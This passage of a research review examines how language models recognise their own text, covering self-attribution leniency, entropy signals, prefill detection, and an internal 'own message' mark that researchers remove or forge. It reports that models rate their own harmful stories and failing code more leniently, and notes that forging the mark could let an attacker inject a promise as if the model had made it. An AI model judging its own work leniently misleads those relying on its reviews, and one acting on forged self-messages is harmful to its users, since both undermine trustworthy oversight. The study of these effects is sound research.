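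A model can also mistake its own imitation of a person's style for that person's writing. Desai and colleagues had Opus write two comments in the style of each of a set of Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. Opus rated 166 users' accounts as familiar and could identify them from real comments. For 74 of these users, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it had imitated. However, the researchers asked for a Reddit username, which didn't prompt Opus to consider itself as a possible author.

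### Judging one's own text more leniently

A model might treat a text as its own even if it can't say who wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, looked for signs of this in models' ratings. They define *self-attribution bias* as a tendency to judge something as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model produced it. This differs from self-attribution of effects because the models rate the text or action, not a reader's response to it.

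In one experiment, models wrote short stories based on ethical dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, then rated the stories' harmfulness from 0 to 10. A story appeared either in a user's turn, with no author given, or in an earlier assistant turn, as if the model had just written it. Models tended to rate their own stories as less harmful when these appeared in the assistant's turn.

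The story's quality can't explain this difference, because the words were the same in both positions. But the comparison shows only that the label matters. To find out whether real authorship matters too, Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's stories. Suppose the average ratings for harmfulness were as follows (these numbers are invented):

| | In a user's turn | In the assistant's turn | Difference |
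|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own story | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Another model's story | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The label alone would then account for one point. The other point for the model's own story would have to come from something about text it really wrote. Khullar and colleagues found this pattern. Ratings usually changed more when the model rating the story had also written it.

According to the appendix, the rating model was told that a different model wrote the text, but it is unclear whether this happened in these comparisons. If it did, the stated author changed along with the real one. This probably wouldn't have mattered much, because another test suggests that such statements have little effect. When prompts for rating insecure code attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other.

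The size of the bias is easier to judge in the experiments on code, because automated tests show which solutions work. When GPT-5 saw its own code in a user's turn, it rated a working solution higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in its own earlier turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single answer. The ratings of failing code rose most. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 code and stayed at 99% even when the code appeared to be its own.

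Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers "in some way". The experiments don't show whether a model responds to its own style or to how closely the text matches what it would have written. The bias also appeared when the researchers removed the reasoning a model had produced before writing, so the bias doesn't depend on the model rereading it.

The bias may not require a belief about authorship. If it came from the model believing that it wrote the story, telling the model so should have more effect than it does. Andreas's account of how models infer an author suggests another explanation. When a mildly offensive story appears in the assistant's turn, the model may infer that the assistant considers such stories acceptable, and then rate the story as that character would. The model's own stories would fit the character better than another model's, which could strengthen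 the effect.

The label doesn't always make models more lenient. In a further experiment, ten models rated essays they had not written, and seven rated them as more harmful on average when the conversation presented them as the model's own. Gemma 3 27B's ratings became 2.4 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's became 0.7 points more lenient. Khullar and colleagues nevertheless describe lenient shifts as more common in this experiment, which would fit these averages only if the harsh shifts were larger. Perhaps some models distance themselves from text in their turn that doesn't sound like them. But the label did make models more lenient about risky computer actions that none of them had taken, so the leniency doesn't always depend on real authorship.

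### From authorship to the reader's reaction

None of these tests measures what a text did to a reader. The harmfulness ratings come closest, since a story can only do harm through its readers, but the models were judging stories in general, and nobody had responded to the stories.

Adding a reader's response to Khullar and colleagues' design could make it a test of whether models attribute effects to their own text. Suppose the furniture shop's customer answers a letter angrily, and the model has to estimate how much of her anger is due to the letter and how much to the second broken table. Either the model or a clerk could have written the letter, and it could appear in the assistant's turn or the user's. If the model attributed less of her anger to the letter when the model had written it and it appeared in the assistant's turn, signs of authorship would be affecting the model's explanation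 of her reaction as well as its evaluation of the letter.

A model that assigned the letter the same share of blame in all four cases might be judging fairly and still be able to tell which letter it wrote. Researchers should therefore also ask it who needs to apologise, because that answer should depend on who wrote the letter even if the share of blame doesn't.

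## Internal signals that mark text as the model's own

A model can fail an authorship test because it gives overly cautious answers about whether it wrote a letter, or because it calls itself by another model's name, even if it internally distinguishes the letter from other writers' letters. Researchers can look for this distinction in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. They can also edit these numbers while the model runs and see whether its output changes. If the output doesn't change, the model may not have been using the information they found.

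### How sure the model is of the next word

*Output entropy* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If p is the probability the model gives to a token, then

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all possible tokens)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. A model that gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3% has an entropy of 0.02 nats. One that divides its probability evenly among six tokens has an entropy of 1.79 nats.

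G. and Lindsey measured values close to these two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. They also report that, across model families and sizes, entropy is three to four times lower on text the model generated itself.

Web pages also differ from chat answers in subject, style and layout, so G. and Lindsey ran a closer comparison. They had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and measured Llama's entropy as it read each set of answers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, and lower still when these appeared in the assistant's turn. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own text. If Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on those. The base version of Llama showed no such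 difference.

The gap between a model's own text and other models' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with around 70 billion parameters and close to zero in models with around 2 billion. At least in small models, much of the three- to fourfold difference therefore probably comes from the chat format and the kind of text.

G. and Lindsey also tested OLMo-3 32B at successive stages of post-training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text, but only in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn, or with no chat format, entropy was higher on its own text. The next stage trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, after which the effect appeared in all three formats. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards then widened the gap. G. and Lindsey were surprised that the effect emerged before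 the model had been trained on its own attempts.

They suggest an explanation based on *surprise*, which is high when a token had a low probability:

surprise = −log(probability the model gave to the token that appeared)

Even a base model becomes more certain about what comes next after a run of unsurprising tokens. Post-training makes a model more confident about the assistant's text, so its own answers contain fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still. G. and Lindsey found activation patterns that tracked surprise, and pushing activations towards the high-surprise patterns raised output entropy. They also found patterns that tracked entropy, but pushing activations across the full range of these patterns, which spans almost one nat, changed output entropy by only about 0.05 nats. The network apparently makes little use of the entropy signal, although researchers can read it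 easily.

If surprise explains the whole effect, the model doesn't need to represent any text as its own. Text by someone who had perfectly mastered the model's style would be equally unsurprising, and so would a passage the model had memorised. One result suggests that surprise isn't the whole explanation. G. and Lindsey replaced the assistant's side of some conversations with answers from a much smaller model, keeping the chat format the same. The patterns that tracked surprise and entropy then pointed in almost unrelated directions. Something in the network had changed with the author, though it could have been responding to the quality of the writing.

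Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, also found a signal that predictability doesn't explain. They had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two, then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell these summaries from human ones. Given one summary of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 98.6% of the time, even when the model wasn't given the article. Ranking the summaries by how predictable they were to the model worked almost as well with the article, but no better than chance without it. But as in AwarenessBench, the other author was always human, so the classifier may only detect machine-written text in general, not the model's own. The result also doesn't show that the model uses the signal, because it was read by the researchers' classifier.

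The entropy effect suggests that what counts as a model's "own" text depends on both the network and the character it plays. When G. and Lindsey told all five models to write as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. But in Llama, which they tested with eight characters, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the default Assistant.

### What the model was about to write

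G. and Lindsey argue that post-trained models given an open request, such as "think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", settle on a topic before their first word rather than leaving the choice open until they have to name one. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight such requests. In every case, Llama's answers concentrated on fewer topics after post-training than before.

A model with a strong favourite would produce the same pattern even if it chose the food only on reaching the word, so they also used prefills. They started the answer with "Haggis is", either after the request to think of a food or after a request to describe haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy after the first request, as we would expect if the prefill conflicted with a food the model had already chosen, and the same happened with the other seven topics. In the base model, the effect was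 reversed, perhaps because naming haggis narrowed down an answer that was still open.

To test whether Llama could report such a conflict, G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. Llama had to answer the question and then say whether researchers had written that beginning. As a model processes a conversation, it stores some of its activations for each token to use later. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from the paired request.

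If Llama has freely chosen to write about pizza and the researchers replace its stored state for "think of a food" with the one for "describe haggis", Llama reports a prefill that never happened. They produced this error in all eight topics, though the timing of the swap mattered in some. They could also stop Llama from detecting real prefills. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the state that matched the prefill lowered this to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

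The swap worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer, just before it began checking for signs of a prefill. The model therefore seems to make the comparison during that check, rather than as it writes.

G. and Lindsey then divided the effect of the swap into two parts. Adding only the part in the directions that track entropy and surprise left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model's implicit response to its own text thus uses a different mechanism from its explicit reports, which may help explain why models do so badly when researchers ask them directly which text is theirs.

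However, the swap may not isolate an intention. The stored state for "describe haggis" also contains the request for haggis, so Llama might have inferred a prefill because an answer about pizza doesn't fit that request. That mismatch can't explain how it detected real prefills before the swap, since haggis is a good answer to "think of a food". But Llama was also instructed to look for phrasing it wouldn't naturally choose, and it may have flagged "Haggis is" as an abrupt way to start.

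In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) changed the stored state more selectively. Claude models read a sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word like "bread" as the answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

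Lindsey then repeated the test but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence. This time, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern only after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

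The model could be retrieving the word it had been about to produce, or recomputing from the altered activations what the sentence would have evoked. Either way, it uses information that is missing from the transcript. Someone who knew the model's style perfectly couldn't make this check with only the transcript, so the check is better evidence of access to intentions than any test that pastes a finished text into a new conversation.

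A model would probably not always notice a change to its internal signals. In a related test, Lindsey added a concept to Opus 4.1's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Even at the best layer and strength, the model detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials, though it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

### Identical text under three labels

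These experiments vary whether the model generated the text. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead varied only the label. They placed each of 150 short descriptions in assistant, user and system messages and compared the activations in 25 open-weight models. None of the descriptions contained instructions or words such as "I" and "you".

The researchers supplied all the text, so the model's "own message" is just the one the chat template labels as the model's. They consider this a reasonable test because a deployed model has to rely on its context as the record of what it wrote. But a model that passes could still treat an apology as its own when a clerk wrote it and prefilled it into the model's turn.

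To find out whether a model treats the assistant message as special, they measured the distances between the three sets of activations:

assistant ratio = distance between user and system versions ÷ average distance from the assistant version to the other two

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 6 units from each. The assistant ratio is then 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and the user and system ratios are both 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. The assistant ratio is the lowest because the assistant version is far from the other two, which are close together. Li and colleagues counted a layer as carrying the mark if the assistant ratio was the lowest for at least 80% of the 75 descriptions they held back for testing. They counted a model as having the mark if at least one layer beyond the first third of the network carried it.

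Thirteen of the 25 models had an internal signal that marked text as their own. In Qwen3.8-27B, the representation of the assistant version of a message was distinct from those of the user and system versions at all 64 layers. The signal also affected the models' predictions when nobody asked about authorship. The further the assistant version was from the other two at the last layer, the more its predicted next tokens differed from theirs.

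Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message, with the options "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages. Seven models met this threshold. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77% for assistant messages and at most 7% for the other two types.

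All seven had the mark, six others had the mark but did not recognise their messages, and twelve had neither. If the two were unrelated, the chance that all seven would fall among the thirteen marked models is

(ways to choose 7 models from 13) ÷ (ways to choose 7 from 25) = 1,716 ÷ 480,700 ≈ 0.004

This calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developers. Reasoning before answering didn't help models without the mark, which labeled at most 8% of their assistant messages as their own.

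It is odd that so many models failed, since the answer appears in the template right before the message. The format of the test may partly explain this, because the conversation opened with the assistant's message, which rarely happens in practice. When Li and colleagues put a user's request first, Gemma-4-31B also recognised its messages, and again no model did so without the mark.

The mark doesn't seem to come with general ability. Published scores on a test of graduate-level science were unrelated to whether a model had the mark or used it to recognise its own messages. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lacked it, so it must depend on training. Li and colleagues suggest that it forms when models learn to act as agents and need to keep their own records apart from everything else they read, but they haven't tested this.

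The mark depends heavily on formatting in Qwen3.8-27B when the model runs without reasoning. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left it out, the mark survived at only 9 of 64 layers, all near the start of the network, and the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. By their criterion, the model would then no longer have the mark. With reasoning switched on, the mark remained at 51 layers and the model still attributed 63% of its messages to itself. The two gpt-oss models also kept the mark and mostly recognised their messages when the researchers hid the extra formatting, so formatting can't explain every result.

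### Removing and creating recognition

To test whether models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it without changing the role label. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the activations for assistant and user messages differed most. To remove the mark, they gave an assistant message the values along these directions that the same text had as a user message. To create it, they did the reverse.

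They report each result as a share of the original gap. For example, gpt-oss-20b answered "you" for 77% of assistant messages and no user messages. Adding the mark to user messages closed 60% of this gap, so the model claimed about 46% of them. The results, in per cent, include these:

| Model | Claims assistant messages | Claims user messages | Gap closed by removing the mark | Gap closed by adding it |
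|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99 | 0 | 97 | 52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 80 | 4 | 100 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77 | 0 | 99 | 60 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41 | 9 | 130 | 126 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38 | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24 | 5 | 90 | 103 |

Removing the mark worked in every model, but adding it had much more varied effects. The edits didn't damage the models' reading or arithmetic. The models still correctly named the last number in the message and correctly multiplied two unrelated numbers at least 93% of the time.

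The evidence is weaker for MiMo and EXAONE. They recognised fewer messages to begin with, and editing eight random directions instead of the fitted ones also closed 36% of the gap for MiMo and 21% for EXAONE. Random edits had almost no effect in the other models.

A model could answer the question about authorship without grasping that it *is* the assistant. The correct option contains the words "the AI assistant", which the model could match to the label on the message, as a third party could. Perry's discovery about the sugar changed what he did next, so a better test would look at what a model does.

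### A game that depends on who wrote a message

Li and colleagues designed a number-guessing game for this purpose, in which the model is never asked who wrote a message. One player, the setter, thinks of a number, and the other tries to guess it. In one message, the writer says they are the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message is in the assistant's turn, since the model is then the setter, and guess a number if it is in the user's turn.

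MiMo and EXAONE acted as the setter in nearly every trial game, whoever had made the announcement, so the researchers didn't test edits on them. The other models played up to 100 games in each condition under two versions of the rules, the longer of which had one extra sentence. The table shows how the edits changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter, in percentage points:

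| Model | Rules | Mark removed from assistant's announcement | Mark added to user's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | longer | −100 | +20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | shorter | −53 | +56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | longer | −36 | +72 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | shorter | −8 | +52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | longer | 0 | +66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | shorter | −41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | longer | −4 | 0 |
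| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | shorter | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | longer | 0 | +25 |

No edit moved a model's role in the wrong direction, and random edits changed it by at most 2 points. Once the researchers removed the mark from gpt-oss-120b's announcement, the model never acted as the setter.

Li and colleagues conclude that models use this mark both to recognise their own messages and to play the game. The table supports a weaker claim for Qwen. When Qwen answered without reasoning, removing the mark stopped it from claiming its messages, but it still acted as the setter in every game where the assistant's turn contained the announcement. It must have identified its role some other way, possibly from the label itself, which the edits hadn't changed.

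The game comes closer to testing first-person knowledge than the direct question does, because the model has to act on the fact that the announcement is its own. It also shows the danger of a mark that someone else can create. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document so that a model will follow them as if they came from its user. Li and colleagues point out that adding the mark causes the same kind of confusion about who wrote what. An attacker who made a refund promise look like the shop model's own earlier message might get the model to honour it.

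### The comparison with animals

Li and colleagues compare the mark to *corollary discharge*, which nearly all animals use to tag signals they have produced themselves. When an animal moves, its brain sends the sensory system a copy of the command or of the expected sensations. As *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) explains, this lets the brain respond less to the effects of its own actions and attend to outside events. This is why a singing cricket doesn't respond to its own chirps as it would to another cricket's, and why people can't tickle themselves.

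The comparison helps distinguish marking one's own actions internally from recognising oneself or one's work. Most species with corollary discharge fail to recognise themselves in a mirror, and six of the models carry the mark but don't recognise their own messages.

An animal's brain produces corollary discharge as part of making a movement, whereas the mark Li and colleagues found depends on a label that anyone can write. A cricket with such a mark would ignore any chirp that had the right label, including a rival's. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude seems to check a word against earlier activations, which is more like corollary discharge because the result depends on what the system was going to do.

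The small networks in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) resemble the animal case more closely. They learned to send signals and received an echo of each one. When the researchers replaced a signal on its way out, the echo matched the replacement rather than the signal the network had selected. The networks tried to correct the mistake, so they must have been comparing the echo with the signal they had selected. In eight of ten training runs, the corrections stopped when the researchers silenced the echo.

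Corollary discharge can also carry a prediction of the action's effects, which may contribute to the sense of having caused them. For a model that writes a letter to a customer, the equivalent would be a prediction of her reply, which the model could compare with the reply she sends. The experiments with models described so far in this section test whether the model intended to write "bread", or whether a message counts as its own, but not how the message affected anyone.

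### Signals about the reader

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) looked for signs of persuasion in a model's activations. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of activations. One probe detected whether the listener had been persuaded, another the persuader's strategy, and others the listener's personality traits. They trained the probes on about 100 conversations of each kind, all written by GPT-4o.

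They then ran Llama-3.2-3B on conversations it hadn't written. In one collection, people tried to persuade each other to donate to charity. The probe for persuasion worked best around the middle of these conversations, when listeners usually said whether they would give. In a collection written by GPT models, listeners usually made up their minds in the last turn or two, and the probe's accuracy rose there. Politeness could also mislead the probe. In one failed attempt at persuasion, its estimate dropped when the listener refused, then rose when the two wished each other a nice day.

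The probe therefore seems to detect a reaction that the listener has already expressed, which is easier than predicting one. Its accuracy was low early in the charity conversations, before listeners had shown their intentions. To test whether the model represents a prediction of the listener's reaction, researchers would need to read the activations after the persuader's message but before the reply, and check whether those activations predict the reply better than the earlier conversation does.

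Jaipersaud and colleagues also had mixed results with personality. Probes were best at estimating how extraverted a listener was, while asking the model worked better for conscientiousness. Llama only observed the persuasion, much as models only observe events in false-belief tests, and the researchers read its activations without editing them. We therefore don't know whether Llama would use this information if it were doing the persuading.

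*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including separate ones for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. Such representations could help a model connect a reader's reaction to a speaker, for example by keeping a customer's anger apart from the tone of the model's own letter. The model would still need to represent that the letter had caused the anger.

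### The missing connection

Researchers have found signals inside language models that mark a message as the model's own, and others that indicate a reader has been persuaded. A model could have both without connecting them, and no study published by October 2026 appears to have tested whether models combine them.

Researchers could adapt the number-guessing game to look for a connection. The furniture shop's rules would state that whoever wrote a letter that upset a customer must apologise for it. The letter would appear in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and the customer would then complain about either the letter's tone or the table leg. The model should apologise for the letter only if it appeared in the assistant's turn and the customer complained about its tone.

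Researchers could then edit each signal separately. If the model combines them, removing the mark should stop the apology when the customer is angry about the letter's tone, and so should changing the represented cause of her anger from the tone to the table leg. Adding the mark to a clerk's letter should produce an apology only if that letter caused her anger. If the model instead apologised for any letter with the mark, whatever she was complaining about, it would be responding to authorship alone.

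Because the mark depends on the label, the researchers would also have to vary the real author independently of the label, as in the tests proposed earlier. They would also need a version that stops before the customer replies and asks the model whether to send the letter or rewrite it. A model that can attribute her anger to its letter after she replies may not have predicted that anger beforehand.
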